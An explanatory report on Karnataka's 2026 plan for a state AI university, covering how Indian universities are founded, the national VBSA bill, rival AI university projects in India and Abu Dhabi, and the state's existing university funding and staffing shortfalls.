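# Karnataka's plan for a government-sponsored AI university

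## Karnataka's technology industry and how an Indian state creates a university

On 14 July 2026 DK Shivakumar, the chief minister of the south Indian state of Karnataka, announced that the state would set up what he called India's first government-driven artificial intelligence (AI) university, in Bengaluru, the state capital. The project is now called Karnataka Artificial Intelligence University (KAIU). On 3 December Hindustan Times reported in *Karnataka Cabinet approves bills to protect Kannada identity, establish AI varsity* (2026) that the state cabinet had approved a bill to create it. The legislature still has to pass the bill, and much else must happen before anyone can enrol for a degree.

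### Bengaluru's software economy

Bengaluru is the main centre of India's software industry. Indian companies such as Infosys and Wipro, both headquartered in the city, sell software and IT services to clients abroad. Multinationals run global capability centres (GCCs) there, which are offices where they do engineering, research or back-office work with their own staff rather than outsourcing it. Many start-ups have grown up around both kinds of business.

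The figures published with the plan for the AI university come from the state government or from press reports of its events. In the July speech, Shivakumar said that Karnataka contributes nearly 40% of India's software exports and that Bengaluru has over 17,000 start-ups and thousands of GCCs, according to The Hitavada's *Karnataka CM announces India’s first Govt-driven AI University* (2026). Ten days later, the news agency ANI's *Karnataka Plans AI University, Rural Education Push* (2026) reported that the exports were expected to be worth more than Rs 5.5 lakh crore this year. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so this is 5.5 trillion rupees.

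These figures are a politician's round numbers and a forecast. In the sentence The Hitavada reported, Shivakumar gave no year or source for any of the three claims, and ANI did not attribute the forecast to anyone in its summary. If Rs 5.5 lakh crore is 40% of the national total, India exports about Rs 13.75 lakh crore of software a year. If the national total is well above that, either the state's share is smaller than claimed or the forecast is too low. The number of start-ups depends on whether the count includes any young technology company or only, say, firms formally recognised by the central government. "Thousands" of GCCs is the least precise figure, since a multinational with four offices in the city may be counted once or four times.

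The difference between a 40% and a 30% share matters little for the AI university, because a campus in Bengaluru would be near a great many technology employers either way. Export totals don't show whether those employers would hire the people the university trains.

### Who governs Karnataka

India is a federation, and each state has its own parliamentary government beneath the national one, which Indians call the Union or central government. The chief minister leads the party or coalition with a majority in the state's lower house and chooses the other ministers. The cabinet of senior ministers sets policy and decides which bills the government will introduce. The governor is the formal head of the state. The president of India appoints the governor on the advice of the Union government, so a state governed by one party may have a governor chosen by its rivals in the Union government.

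The Congress party has governed Karnataka since 2023, while the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) leads the Union government. The governor is Thaawarchand Gehlot. Karnataka is one of the few states whose legislature has two houses. Voters directly elect the 224 members of the Legislative Assembly. The Legislative Council, which has 75 members, can delay an ordinary bill but cannot block it. If the Council rejects a bill, does not pass it within three months or insists on changes, the Assembly can pass it again, and the Council can then delay it for at most one more month.

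Shivakumar was new as chief minister when he announced the university. His predecessor Siddaramaiah, also of Congress, resigned on 28 May 2026. The party's legislators elected Shivakumar, then deputy chief minister, as their leader on 30 May, and Gehlot swore him in on 3 June, as The Hitavada reported in *Shivakumar takes oath as K’taka CM* (2026). The Pioneer's *Shivakumar takes charge as Karnataka CM* (2026) gives the same dates and describes a difficult succession, in which Shivakumar needed to keep the support of Siddaramaiah's followers and of the minorities, backward classes and Dalits whose votes had helped bring Congress to power in 2023.

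The speech on the university came six weeks after Shivakumar took the oath. That is a short time to conceive a university from scratch, but 11 of the 13 ministers sworn in with him had served under Siddaramaiah, so work begun in the old cabinet could continue in the new one.

### Kinds of degree-awarding institution

India's Constitution divides power over universities between the states and the central government. Both may make laws on education. According to *The Viksit Bharat Shiksha Adhishthan Bill, 2025* (Choudhary and Menon, 2026), a brief for the Delhi research body PRS Legislative Research, states can incorporate, regulate and wind up universities, while the centre coordinates higher education and determines its standards. The centre does this largely through the University Grants Commission (UGC), which sets minimum standards for universities and distributes central grants. In April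 2026 the UGC had 1,290 universities under it.

Indian law knows several kinds of institution that may award degrees, and Karnataka has examples of each.

| Kind | What creates it | Who stands behind it | Example in Karnataka |
|---|---|---|---|
| State public university | Act of the state legislature | State government | Bangalore University |
| Private university | Act of the state legislature | A sponsoring trust, society or company | Azim Premji University, Bengaluru |
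| Central university | Act of Parliament | Union government | Central University of Karnataka, Kalaburagi district |
| Deemed university | Order of the Union government, on the UGC's advice | A public or private body | Indian Institute of Science, Bengaluru |
| Institute of national importance | Act of Parliament | Usually the Union government | Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad |

An Act of the Karnataka legislature can create either a state public university or a private one. The two differ in who runs them and who is responsible for funding them. A deemed university has no Act of its own. It begins as an institution set up as, for instance, a society or trust, and the Union government later lets it award degrees in its own name. Institutes of national importance, including the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), are governed by their own statutes and have had wide freedom over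 admissions, courses and examinations.

This list does not include "government-driven" or "government sponsored", the phrase Hindustan Times used for the same announcement in *Karnataka to set up 1st govt-driven AI varsity* (2026). Both terms suggest a state public university. A bill before the state legislature fits that reading, but a private university needs one too. It is therefore hard to tell from the label alone which type of university is planned, especially since part of the money is to come from companies and donors.

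### From a draft bill to the first students

A state public university begins as a draft bill, which officials of the responsible department write with the state's law department. The draft sets out the university's name, headquarters, powers, officers, governing bodies and funding sources. It then goes to the cabinet, whose approval commits the government to introducing the bill but has no legal effect on anyone outside the government. The AI university had reached this stage by 3 December 2026.

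Both houses of the legislature must consider the bill next. A government with a secure majority in the Assembly can expect to pass it because the Council's powers are limited, though members may amend it first.

The bill then goes to the governor, and the state government loses control of the timetable. Under Article 200 of the Constitution, as the Supreme Court reads it, the governor can sign the bill, reserve it for the president of India, or withhold assent and return it to the legislature. If the houses pass a returned bill again, the governor can no longer withhold assent. The Constitution sets no deadline in days for the governor's first decision.

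The bill becomes an Act when the governor signs it, and the state publishes the Act in its official gazette. Many university Acts take effect only on a date the government sets in a later notification, so an Act can be on the statute book for some time without the university having been set up.

A state university gets its power to award degrees from the Act that establishes it. Choudhary and Menon explain that the UGC Act of 1956 allows only three kinds of institution to award degrees: universities established by a central or state Act, institutions specially empowered by Parliament, and deemed universities. Other colleges teach for the degrees of the university they are affiliated with. Until Karnataka's bill is law and in force, courses under the AI university's name can therefore lead to a certificate but not to a degree from the university itself.

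The vice-chancellor runs an Indian university. The chancellor, who is the governor in most state public universities, has a largely ceremonial role, with some say over appointments. A vice-chancellor is usually chosen through committees that include members sent by the university's own bodies. A new university has no such bodies, so its Act will normally contain a separate rule for the first appointment. The first vice-chancellor hires the first staff, sets up the governing bodies and gets the courses written.

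A new state university deals with the UGC on two separate matters, recognition and central funding. The UGC keeps a list of universities that meet the legal definition, and a new state university asks to be added to it. Students, employers and other universities can use the list to check that the degrees are valid, but the power to award them comes from the state's Act. Section 12B of the UGC Act bars any university founded since June 1972 from receiving central grants, including those from other centrally funded bodies, until the UGC has declared it fit to receive them. A university can hardly qualify on its first day, because the UGC looks at staff, buildings and teaching, but it can admit students well before it qualifies. In its first years, it therefore has to rely on state funding, fees, gifts and contracts.

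None of these steps measures how well a university teaches. UGC norms cover governance, premises, the number and qualifications of teachers, and minimum standards of instruction. Expert committees have complained that the entry requirements mostly concern inputs such as land, buildings and capital. Accreditation, in which an outside body assesses a university's teaching, research and management, is voluntary. Choudhary and Menon report that only 38% of Indian universities were accredited in 2022.

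### The national bill to replace the UGC

On 15 December 2025 the Union government introduced the Viksit Bharat Shiksha Adhishthan (VBSA) Bill (roughly, "foundation for education in a developed India") in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. The bill would replace the UGC and the national regulators for technical education and teacher training with a single commission, which would have one council each for regulation, academic standards and accreditation.

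A university founded by a state Act would keep its power to award degrees under the new law, but it would need the regulatory council's approval before opening a second campus. Since 2018, universities with good enough accreditation scores have been able to open some centres without approval. Repeated breaches of the law could cost the university up to Rs 75 lakh (7.5 million rupees). The power to give grants would pass to the Union education ministry rather than the new commission.

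The last point has caused the sharpest dispute with the states. The government of Telangana, Karnataka's neighbour, complained that the centre would fully regulate state universities without any legal guarantee of central funding, and that they might have to pay fines to the centre out of state budgets. *VBSA Bill* (Chettri, 2026), an article on the education news site Careers360, describes how a joint committee of Parliament responded to such objections in its draft report. The committee sided with the ministry on keeping regulation and funding separate, reasoning that one body doing both would have a conflict of interest. It also accepted the ministry's assurance that the governance of state universities would stay with the states. But it wanted the ministry to set up a successor to the UGC's grants as early as possible, and it asked for at least three state nominees on each council, for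 terms of at least three years. The bill offers the states one-year turns on two of the councils and no seat on the accreditation council. Existing deemed universities would become full universities, and the category would be abolished.

Telangana's complaint is directly relevant to the AI university. Section 12B at least sets out what a new state university must do to qualify for central grants. If the bill passes as it stands, the AI university would have to seek grants through whatever scheme the ministry chose to run.

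The bill has moved slowly. Parliament sent it to the 31-member committee the day after its introduction. The committee listed Karnataka's government among its witnesses for 18 June 2026, a fortnight after Shivakumar took office. It planned to adopt its report on 17 July but cancelled that meeting. Nair (2026), in *JPC cancels higher education bill meeting, report adoption stuck*, attributed the cancellation to the BJP's need for its allies' votes on a separate bill to redraw parliamentary constituencies (delimitation), which made it unwise to press them on a measure that some of them disliked. Shukla (2026), also titled *VBSA Bill*, is compatible with this account, noting that the committee gave no reason and that the cancellation followed public protests over leaked examination papers.

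The Lok Sabha had given the committee until the last week of the monsoon session to report, according to its *Motion Regarding Report of Joint Committee on The Viksit Bharat Shiksha Adhishthan*. By 6 August the committee was asking for more time. It went back to hearing witnesses in September, when Hindustan Times, in *JPC on Viksit Bharat bill to meet on Sept 11* (2026), announced a session with experts from Himachal Pradesh after a gap of more than a month. As of 5 December, PRS Legislative Research's record of the committee's sittings listed none after 11 September.

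Both houses have since passed the delimitation bill, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*. This removes one obstacle, because the BJP no longer has that reason to spare its allies. But the winter session runs only from 21 to 30 December, which leaves little time for a committee to adopt a report and for both houses to debate a contested bill. Unless Parliament passes the bill by then, Karnataka's new university will still have to apply to the UGC.

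## Earlier AI universities and the claim to be India's first

Shivakumar claimed only that the university would be the first in India. Abu Dhabi had announced a government AI university almost seven years earlier, and the backers of at least four other Indian projects had already called theirs the first AI university, or the first of some kind. Several of those projects have produced little beyond announcements. A fair test of Karnataka's claim therefore has to distinguish between projects that governments promised, those that legislatures enacted, and those that enrolled students.

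### Abu Dhabi's AI university

Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) on 16 October 2019. According to the founding statement, PR Newswire's *Abu Dhabi Announces the Establishment of the World's First Graduate Level AI University* (2019), it would offer only master's and doctoral degrees, in machine learning (programs that learn from data), computer vision (analyzing images) and natural language processing (handling human language). Every student would receive a full scholarship, a monthly allowance, health insurance and housing. A government minister chaired the board of trustees, which included computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University.

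The UAE's AI-focused university was due to start classes in September 2020. But two days after its announcement, Times Higher Education's *UAE claims world first with AI-focused university* (2019) reported that the UAE claimed to have opened it. Press reports of the Indian projects similarly blur the difference between announcing a university and opening one.

MBZUAI has since expanded beyond its three original subjects. By autumn 2025 it also taught computer science, robotics, statistics and applied AI. The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) reported that it took 403 new students that autumn, including its first undergraduates, from more than 8,000 applications. On 20 August 2026, MBZUAI (2026) reported that it had more than 900 students and 140 faculty members, 24 of whom had joined since January. The new intake included its first students of computational biology and of human-computer interaction,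 the study of how people use machines.

Those numbers come to between six and seven students per faculty member, a ratio that very few public universities can afford. The UAE's leaders set the university up partly as a think tank to advise government and business, according to MBZUAI's *Our university*, and it works towards the government's strategic priorities. So a government can build a functioning AI university in under seven years, but Abu Dhabi did it with full scholarships, international recruitment and a small student body, which Karnataka could copy only at great expense.

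### A digital university in Kerala and a private one near Mumbai

The oldest public candidate for India's first AI university is the Kerala University of Digital Sciences, Innovation and Technology, usually called Digital University Kerala. The Kerala government formed it from a postgraduate institute in Thiruvananthapuram in 2020 by ordinance, a temporary law that a state government can issue while the legislature is not sitting. An Act followed in 2021. The university admits students and teaches AI at postgraduate level, but its remit is digital technology as a whole, including electronics and the digital humanities.

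Universal AI University, at Karjat near Mumbai, has "AI" in its name, unlike Digital University Kerala. It is a private university under an Act of the Maharashtra legislature. According to its *Accreditations* page, the state cabinet gave its approval on 13 December 2022 and the Act took effect on 25 January 2023. The Maharashtra government then set 28 April 2023 as the date from which the university could operate. The University Grants Commission (2023) wrote to the university about the Act that July, after receiving attested copies of it. EducationWorld reported that teaching began on 1 August 2023.

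The university held its first classes less than eight months after cabinet approval. That speed is a poor guide to how quickly Karnataka is likely to move, because the founders already ran a business school and built the university on it. A public university that starts with no staff or students has more to do.

The weaker of two objections to counting Universal AI University as India's first AI university concerns its subjects. In the university's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, the founding vice-chancellor, Simon Mak, lists five schools: AI and future technologies; design; social sciences and liberal arts; management; and music, sound and cinematics. That looks like a general private university with AI in its name. Mak answers that the whole curriculum involves AI, and that every graduate will be either a developer or an expert user of it. That definition covers a music graduate who composes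 with AI tools, and it would soon cover the graduates of almost any university. Still, the university teaches students in a dedicated AI school, which none of the state plans has achieved.

The university's sponsoring body is a company, the Strive India Education Foundation, which nominated five members of the governing council. The state government may nominate two, but had filled neither seat when the university published the report. The university is not government-driven, so its existence is consistent with Shivakumar's wording.

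EducationWorld went further than the university's own slogan and wrongly called the university the first in India to offer specialised AI degrees. The Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad, a public institution, started a bachelor's degree in AI in 2019.

### Plans in Maharashtra, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh

On 1 February 2025, Maharashtra's information technology minister, Ashish Shelar, said that the state would establish the first AI university in the country and had formed a task force to plan it, according to Careers360's *Task force formed to set up AI university in Maharashtra* (2025). The new university would be public. Maharashtra had licensed a private one, Universal AI University, two years earlier, and it had been teaching for eighteen months.

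The chief civil servant of Maharashtra's information technology department was to chair the 22-member task force, which included members from the Indian Institute of Technology in Mumbai, the software trade body NASSCOM and AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *22-member Task Force set up to Start India's First AI University*. It resembles the planning committee that Karnataka later appointed. Appointing such a committee does not commit a government to opening a university, and no bill, campus or admission date is known to have followed from Maharashtra's by December 2026.

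Two days after Shelar's announcement, D Sridhar Babu, Telangana's minister for information technology and industries, said the state planned an AI university inside AI City, a technology district it intended to build near Hyderabad. The headline of The New Indian Express' report, *Investors Invited to Help Set Up AI Varsity* (2025), suggests that the government did not mean to pay for the whole university.

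Ten months later, on 1 December 2025, the minister, Sridhar Babu, said that the university would open within two months with technical help from leading foreign universities. He said it would train software engineers and students near the end of their degrees. The Siasat Daily reported this in *AI University to begin operations in 2 months*. On 5 December the state signed an agreement with Deakin University in Australia for a centre of excellence in AI. The centre would be housed in the AI university, which The South First still called "upcoming". The deadline passed at the start of February 2026, and no opening is known. The people it was meant to train also suggest a training centre for those already in work or close to it, which could open without an Act.

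Andhra Pradesh has had two projects, which are easy to confuse because both are connected with Amaravati, the capital the state is building. The older one involves Nvidia, the American AI chip maker. The Week's *Andhra Pradesh taking bold initiatives to lead India's AI revolution CM* (2025) reports that the state and the company signed a memorandum of understanding on 6 June 2025 to advance a proposed AI university. Such a memorandum is a statement of intent and usually binds neither side. Business Standard reported that Nvidia would help identify the software and hardware the university needed, which is a much smaller commitment than paying for them. The state's information technology minister, Nara Lokesh, spoke of training 10,000 students in AI skills.

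In January 2026 the Andhra Pradesh government set 19 February as the opening date for what it called India's first dedicated AI university, according to Bizz Buzz's *Andhra Pradesh partners with NVIDIA to set up India's first AI university* (2026). The university is not known to have opened that day. On 20 February the state signed a different agreement with the National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology (NIELIT), a training and examining body under the Union ministry for electronics and information technology. The ministry's announcement, Digital India's *NIELIT to Establish India's First Dedicated Quantum & AI University Campus* (2026), does not mention Nvidia. It is unclear whether NIELIT's campus has replaced the earlier project or will exist alongside it.

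The NIELIT campus is Karnataka's strongest public rival. On 27 August 2026, at a meeting chaired by Chief Minister N Chandrababu Naidu, the authority building Amaravati approved the campus on an 8.5-acre site. Business Standard's *Amaravati to house India's first dedicated Quantum and AI University campus* (2026) gives the proposed cost as Rs 730.70 crore (7.3 billion rupees) over five years, all of which the Union ministry would pay. The campus would offer courses from diplomas to doctorates and train about 8,250 people, at a cost of nearly Rs 9 lakh per person. Much of the money would go on laboratories and clean rooms for quantum devices and computer chips, which the campus would teach alongside AI.

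Andhra Pradesh has avoided much of the procedure that Karnataka faces because NIELIT is already a deemed university, with its main campus in Punjab and 11 constituent units, and needs no new state Act. NIELIT also brings funding from its own ministry, which a new state university cannot count on, but the state gets a branch of a national institution that answers to the central government. When rumours spread that NIELIT would close its older centre in Tirupati, it replied that Amaravati would be its second centre in the state and that each state could have up to three, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

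NIELIT's timetable seems to have slipped too. Courses were to start in September 2026 in borrowed rooms at Acharya Nagarjuna University in Guntur. On 27 November, Andhrajyothy's *క్వాంటం విప్లవానికి అమరావతి వేదిక!* (2026), a column praising the project, still described short certificate courses and online training as starting within three months. An opinion column is weak evidence for a date, but its author had good reason to mention students if there had been any.

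In all, three public projects in two neighbouring states have passed their opening dates without a known start, which is a reason for caution about any opening date given for Karnataka's AI university.

The Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026) reported on 15 September that Tamil Nadu's higher education department is also preparing a university for AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, climate technology and space technology. The plan came too late to affect Shivakumar's claim, but Tamil Nadu could still open its university before Karnataka does.

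### Where Karnataka's claim holds

The table shows how far each Indian project had got by early December 2026. "None known" means that no public report of a step has come to light, though the step may still have happened.

| Project | Announced | Created by law | Admitting students | Both public and devoted to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital University Kerala | 2020 | Yes, Act of 2021 | Yes | Public, but covers digital technology in general |
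| Universal AI University, Maharashtra | By December 2022 | Yes, in force January 2023 | Yes, since August 2023 | Private; AI is one of five schools |
| Maharashtra state AI university | February 2025 | None known | None known | Planned as both |
| Telangana AI university | February 2025 | None known | Promised for early 2026; none known | Devoted to AI; state sought investors |
| Andhra Pradesh and Nvidia | June 2025 | None known | Promised for 19 February 2026; none known | Devoted to AI; ownership unclear |
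| NIELIT campus, Amaravati | February 2026 | No new Act needed | Promised for September 2026; none known | Public, but shared with quantum technology and chips |
| Karnataka Artificial Intelligence University | July 2026 | Cabinet has approved a bill | No degree students | Planned as both |
| Tamil Nadu technology university | September 2026 | None known | None known | AI is one of at least five fields |

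Karnataka was not the first to announce an AI university. Three state governments had done so by June 2025, more than a year before Shivakumar's speech. It also will not have the first Indian university with AI in its name, because Universal AI University has taught under that name since 2023. ThePrint's *Karnataka CM Shivakumar announces India's first govt-driven AI University* (2026) called the plan "government-driven", which excludes Universal AI University but not Maharashtra's planned public AI university. If a public institution that teaches AI to degree level is enough, the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad and Digital University Kerala were both years ahead of Karnataka.

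Karnataka's claim to be first is strongest on legislation. Its cabinet has approved a bill, Hindustan Times reported on 3 December, which takes it further than any other state is known to have gone towards a public university for AI alone. If the legislature passes the bill and the governor signs it before another state does the same, Karnataka will have the first Indian state public university founded for AI. That would be a real but narrow distinction, and as of December it is still a forecast, as it was in July.

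Karnataka's university could be India's first AI university in law without being the first to teach students. If NIELIT's courses begin by the end of February 2027, Andhra Pradesh will have a public campus with AI in its name and students enrolled. Karnataka could fairly reply that the campus is a branch of an older institution and that its name puts quantum technology first. But if an AI university had to teach only AI, even MBZUAI might not qualify, because it now teaches computational biology.

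### Whether AI needs its own university

Being first would matter little if a separate university were the wrong way to teach AI. Supporters can argue that a university with one field can spend its early money on that field's teachers and computers instead of sharing it with long-established departments. MBZUAI, for example, hired for three specialisms before it added others. A new department in an old university would have had to compete with existing departments for every post.

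The new institution could also have more freedom to change courses and hire staff. In an established Indian state university, syllabus changes go through a board of studies and an academic council, and the same syllabus may bind many affiliated colleges. This process is slow for a subject in which a tool can go out of date within a year. A new Act could create smaller governing bodies and make it easier to hire people from industry. UGC guidelines from 2022 already let universities fill up to a tenth of their posts with "professors of practice", who have professional experience and don't need a doctorate.

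The university would find it harder to gain freedom over pay. State universities generally pay teachers on national scales, and even if the founding Act allowed higher salaries, the university would still need the money for them. In Bengaluru it would be competing with multinational engineering centres for the same people. Quicker approval of courses does not strictly require a new university either, because the state could give an existing one the same powers.

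The remaining advantage is visibility, which is probably the one that tempts governments most. A company or foreign university can attach its name to an AI university more easily than to an expanded computer science department. Andhra Pradesh attracted Nvidia and Telangana attracted Deakin before either state had a university, though both cases also show that such partners may commit little at that stage. The label loses value as more states adopt it, and by September 2026 at least five had plans for a university with AI in its name or among its subjects.

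The most serious objection is the shortage of teachers. People who can teach advanced AI are scarce, and a new public university in Bengaluru would look for them first in the city's existing institutions. Hiring professors from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) would not increase the number in India. If the AI university grew to 900 students, about the present size of MBZUAI, it would need 45 teachers at the usual Indian norm for undergraduate engineering of one for every 20 students. At MBZUAI's ratio it would need 140. Abu Dhabi had far more to spend and took nearly seven years to reach 140.

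The objection is weaker if the university can recruit people who would not otherwise teach in India, such as Indian researchers abroad or engineers who want to teach part-time. Its ability to recruit them depends more on pay and the quality of colleagues than on having "AI" in its name.

Another disadvantage of a single-subject university is its separation from other disciplines. In the July speech, Shivakumar said that AI should help doctors diagnose disease earlier, teachers teach better and farmers get better advice, ThePrint reported. Such work needs doctors, teachers and agricultural scientists who will share their data and keep working with developers when prototypes fail. A general university has many of these people on one campus. A single-subject university has to reach them through agreements with hospitals and other universities, or hire them itself. MBZUAI did the latter with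 its division of biological and life sciences, which made it less of a single-subject university.

Critics of a new university can also argue for expanding an existing institution in Bengaluru instead. IISc has strong departments in computing, engineering and the natural sciences, and already teaches AI to postgraduates. The International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore (IIIT Bangalore), which the state government and the software industry founded in 1999, has the close ties to employers that the new university would have to build. Adding posts and computing power at either could produce results sooner, because both already have laboratories, doctoral students and the power to award degrees.

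The Union government has funded this approach. The Ministry of Education has announced Rs 990 crore (9.9 billion rupees) for three AI centres of excellence over the five financial years to 2027-28. Existing institutions lead the centres, which cover health, agriculture and sustainable cities. An equal split would give each centre Rs 330 crore, less than half the proposed cost of the Amaravati campus. The centres also start with researchers in the fields where AI will be applied. However, they are built mainly for research, so copying them would not enable a state to teach thousands of undergraduates.

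A drawback of expansion for Karnataka is that the state does not run IISc, which answers to its own council and the Union government. IISc is also small and highly selective by design, so state money spent there would probably produce excellent research but few places for students from rural Karnataka. IIIT Bangalore is closer to the state but also small. The case for a new public university is therefore strongest if Karnataka wants many affordable places, and weakest if it wants a research centre to rival MBZUAI, since IISc has a head start of more than a century.

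### What national and state policy say about single-subject universities

National policy leans against specialised universities. In the National Education Policy of July 2020, the Union government set out to phase out single-stream institutions by making them multidisciplinary or part of multidisciplinary clusters. It named technical, legal, medical and agricultural universities among those that should broaden. It also asked universities to offer master's degrees and doctorates in core AI areas such as machine learning, and in combinations of AI with fields such as health care, agriculture and law. A university that taught only core AI subjects would meet the first of these requests but not the second.

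The policy is not a law, so it cannot stop a state legislature from founding an AI university. It could matter when the university applies for grants from the central government, which wants multidisciplinary institutions. An AI university could satisfy the policy by offering joint degrees with medical, agricultural or law schools.

Karnataka's Congress government rejected the national education policy soon after taking office in 2023 and appointed a commission under the economist Sukhadeo Thorat to draft a state policy. In 2024 the government followed the commission's interim advice, dropping the national policy's four-year degree and returning to three years. The commission delivered its full report in August 2025. The state's dispute with the national government has been mostly about the length of degrees, languages and the state's right to decide for itself, and much less about whether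 a university should teach one subject or many.

Karnataka's practice is a better guide to its views on that question. For decades the state has founded public universities for single fields, including Visvesvaraya Technological University for engineering, Rajiv Gandhi University of Health Sciences, Karnataka State Law University and a university for folklore. The three professional universities mainly set syllabuses and examinations for many affiliated colleges, so they can serve a whole profession without employing most of its teachers. An AI university that did its own teaching and research would cost more.

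## Karnataka's other new public universities since 2022

In March 2023 Karnataka's previous government, led by the BJP, opened eight public universities. Within two years a cabinet sub-committee under Shivakumar proposed closing most of them because they lacked land, money and teachers. Their history is the closest evidence of whether the state will staff and fund another.

### Eight universities on Rs 2 crore a year each

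Karnataka had stopped founding universities in 2019. Udayavani's *Govt directs not to set up new universities in state* reported that it had 28 state-run universities and a shortage of funds. By December 2021 the BJP's higher education minister, C N Ashwath Narayan, was promising a university for every district without one. He argued that vast campuses were becoming irrelevant and that technology made compact universities with few staff possible (Udayavani, *Universities in all the districts*, 2021).

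On 21 September 2022 the Legislative Assembly passed a bill creating universities in seven districts (Bagalkot, Bidar, Chamarajanagar, Hassan, Haveri, Kodagu and Koppal) and enlarging an existing one in Mandya. According to the bill's financial memorandum, the seven new universities would cost Rs 14 crore a year to run, or Rs 2 crore (20 million rupees) each. A newly appointed assistant professor is paid roughly Rs 12 lakh a year, so Rs 2 crore would cover about 16 teachers and leave nothing for other costs.

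Members of both main parties had doubts about the new universities, according to Udayavani's *Karnataka assembly okays setting up of new universities in 7 districts* (2022). Krishna Byre Gowda of Congress said setting up one university cost Rs 100-150 crore, plus annual costs, and accused the government of trying to please voters before an election. The Speaker, Vishweshwar Hegde Kageri of the BJP, wanted the state to improve its existing universities as well.

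The low budget made some sense because the district universities were to take over existing affiliated colleges, which would bring in fees. But each college that moved took its fees away from an older university.

The eight universities opened two months before the BJP lost power. South First's *Future of 8 new Karnataka universities hangs in the balance* (2023) reported that they had still received no grants in September 2023, when Congress was in office. The BJP had therefore founded them with too little funding, and Congress was slow to pay it.

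### The proposal to close or merge nine

Chief Minister Siddaramaiah then set up a cabinet sub-committee to review the finances of the state's public universities. Deputy Chief Minister Shivakumar led it, as Siddaramaiah confirmed in the Assembly. Lokmat Times also quoted Shivakumar describing a committee "under my chairmanship".

The sub-committee considered ten universities: the eight district ones and two in Bengaluru, Maharani Cluster University and Nrupathunga University. The Bengaluru universities were also formed from existing institutions. Extracts from the universities law in the Karnataka Legislative Assembly's *The Karnataka State Universities (Amendment) Bill, 2025* (2025) show that amendments of 2019 and 2020 created them from government colleges in the city.

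In mid-February 2025 the sub-committee decided to recommend closing nine of the ten universities, according to WebJosh's *Karnataka Cabinet to decide fate of nine new universities*. It wanted to keep only Bidar, which had 150 affiliated colleges and earned a good income from them, IBTimes India reported. Shivakumar said the law had given each new university Rs 2 crore and no land. Students in Mandya and Chamarajanagar preferred a degree from the University of Mysore, founded more than a century ago, so the new universities there were losing admissions. Lecturers did not want to move to the new universities, partly because they feared for their pay, seniority and pensions.

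The Karnataka State Higher Education Council, which advises the government, had estimated what the universities needed to start properly. Lokmat Times' *K'taka govt to shut 9 new universities; Bidar varsity to escape axe* (2025) puts this at 100 to 200 acres and Rs 342 crore for each university. The Hans India's *Karnataka Plans To Close Nine New Universities, Citing Financial Constraints* gives the same sum for "the universities' first five years", which could also mean the total for all of them. The first reading is more plausible because it fits Byre Gowda's estimate of Rs 100-150 crore for setting up one university plus running costs. On that reading, each university needed 34 times what the 2022 bill provided. Even if Rs 342 crore was the total for all ten, each needed more than three times its allotment.

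Star of Mysore's *Damocles' sword hangs over 10 Universities* (2025) reported some vice-chancellors' objection that closure would hurt poorer students most. This is a serious concern in districts where the alternative is a university in another town, but it applies less to students at affiliated colleges, who would stay in the same classrooms and again receive their degrees from the old university. The BJP argued that universities help a whole region develop and that the government wanted to shut them to save money.

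The government then contradicted itself for a month. On 6 March 2025 Shivakumar told the Assembly that the state was merging the new universities with their parent institutions because they were "not viable", Deccan Herald reported. Earlier that day the higher education minister, M C Sudhakar, had told members there was no clear decision yet, according to Careers360's *Karnataka deputy CM announces merger of new universities with parent institutions*. On 14 March Siddaramaiah said the government would not close any university, but that the cabinet would decide whether to continue them after the sub-committee reported. The leader of the opposition, R Ashoka, likened this to closing a door without locking it, according to The Week's *No decision yet on closing new universities Karnataka CM* (2025).

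No final decision is known to have followed. In November 2025 the law minister, H K Patil, said Shivakumar's sub-committee was one of three that had not reported after more than six months, according to Deccan Herald's *Karnataka okays Rs 36-cr CoEs in Quantum AI, Defence Tech*. The sub-committee had still not reported in March 2026. The higher education department counted 32 public universities in both January 2025 and August 2026, which suggests that it has not closed or merged any. The nine universities remain open but have not received the money that the council thought they needed.

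### Vacant posts and unpaid pensions

The older universities are short of teachers too. The table gives three counts of permanent teaching posts, all of which originally came from the higher education department or its minister.

| Count | Universities | Posts sanctioned | Posts filled | Share vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the BJP government | 23 | 4,158 | 1,892 | 54% |
| January 2025 | 32 | 4,709 | 1,986 | 58% |
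| August 2026 | 32 | 4,483 | 1,477 | 67% |

The earliest row comes from a written reply by Ashwath Narayan, reported by The Hindu, and the second from department data in Deccan Herald. The August 2026 figures are second-hand. In *The Pathetic Condition of Education in Karnataka*, the historian Rezavi (2026) takes them from the newspaper Bangalore Mirror, which got them from the legislature. They agree with a March 2026 reply in which Sudhakar admitted to nearly 3,000 vacant teaching posts and about 6,000 other vacancies. Indresh (2026) reported that reply in *Karnataka*, an article for Organiser. The weekly is close to the BJP's ideological parent body and unsympathetic to a Congress government, but the numbers come from the minister.

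Differences in counting may explain part of the change. South First reported a vacancy rate of 62% in June 2024, higher than the rate seven months later, although there was no large-scale hiring in between. Still, the number of permanent teachers fell by about a quarter between January 2025 and August 2026, even though Sudhakar had promised in June 2024 to fill all the vacancies within four years.

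Guest lecturers, whom universities hire for a term or a year at a time, do much of the teaching instead. Karnataka's public universities had about 3,434 of them in August, more than twice the number of permanent teachers. Kuvempu University had 157% more guest lecturers than sanctioned posts, according to Deccan Herald's *Karnataka universities rely heavily on guest lecturers amid faculty shortage* (2026). Eleven public universities had no permanent teachers in June 2026, one more than in January 2025. Many guest lecturers have doctorates and years of experience, as Rezavi points out, but they can't easily supervise a doctorate or build up a laboratory when they don't know whether they will have a job next year.

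The state's 2026 budget promised to fill 1,000 university teaching posts in phases, a third of the vacancies. By March it had cleared 59 teaching posts at three universities, and in August it was still asking registrars which vacancies were essential. According to a Deccan Herald editorial, the Supreme Court ordered institutions across India in January to fill long-standing vacancies within four months. Karnataka's universities had therefore missed that deadline by August.

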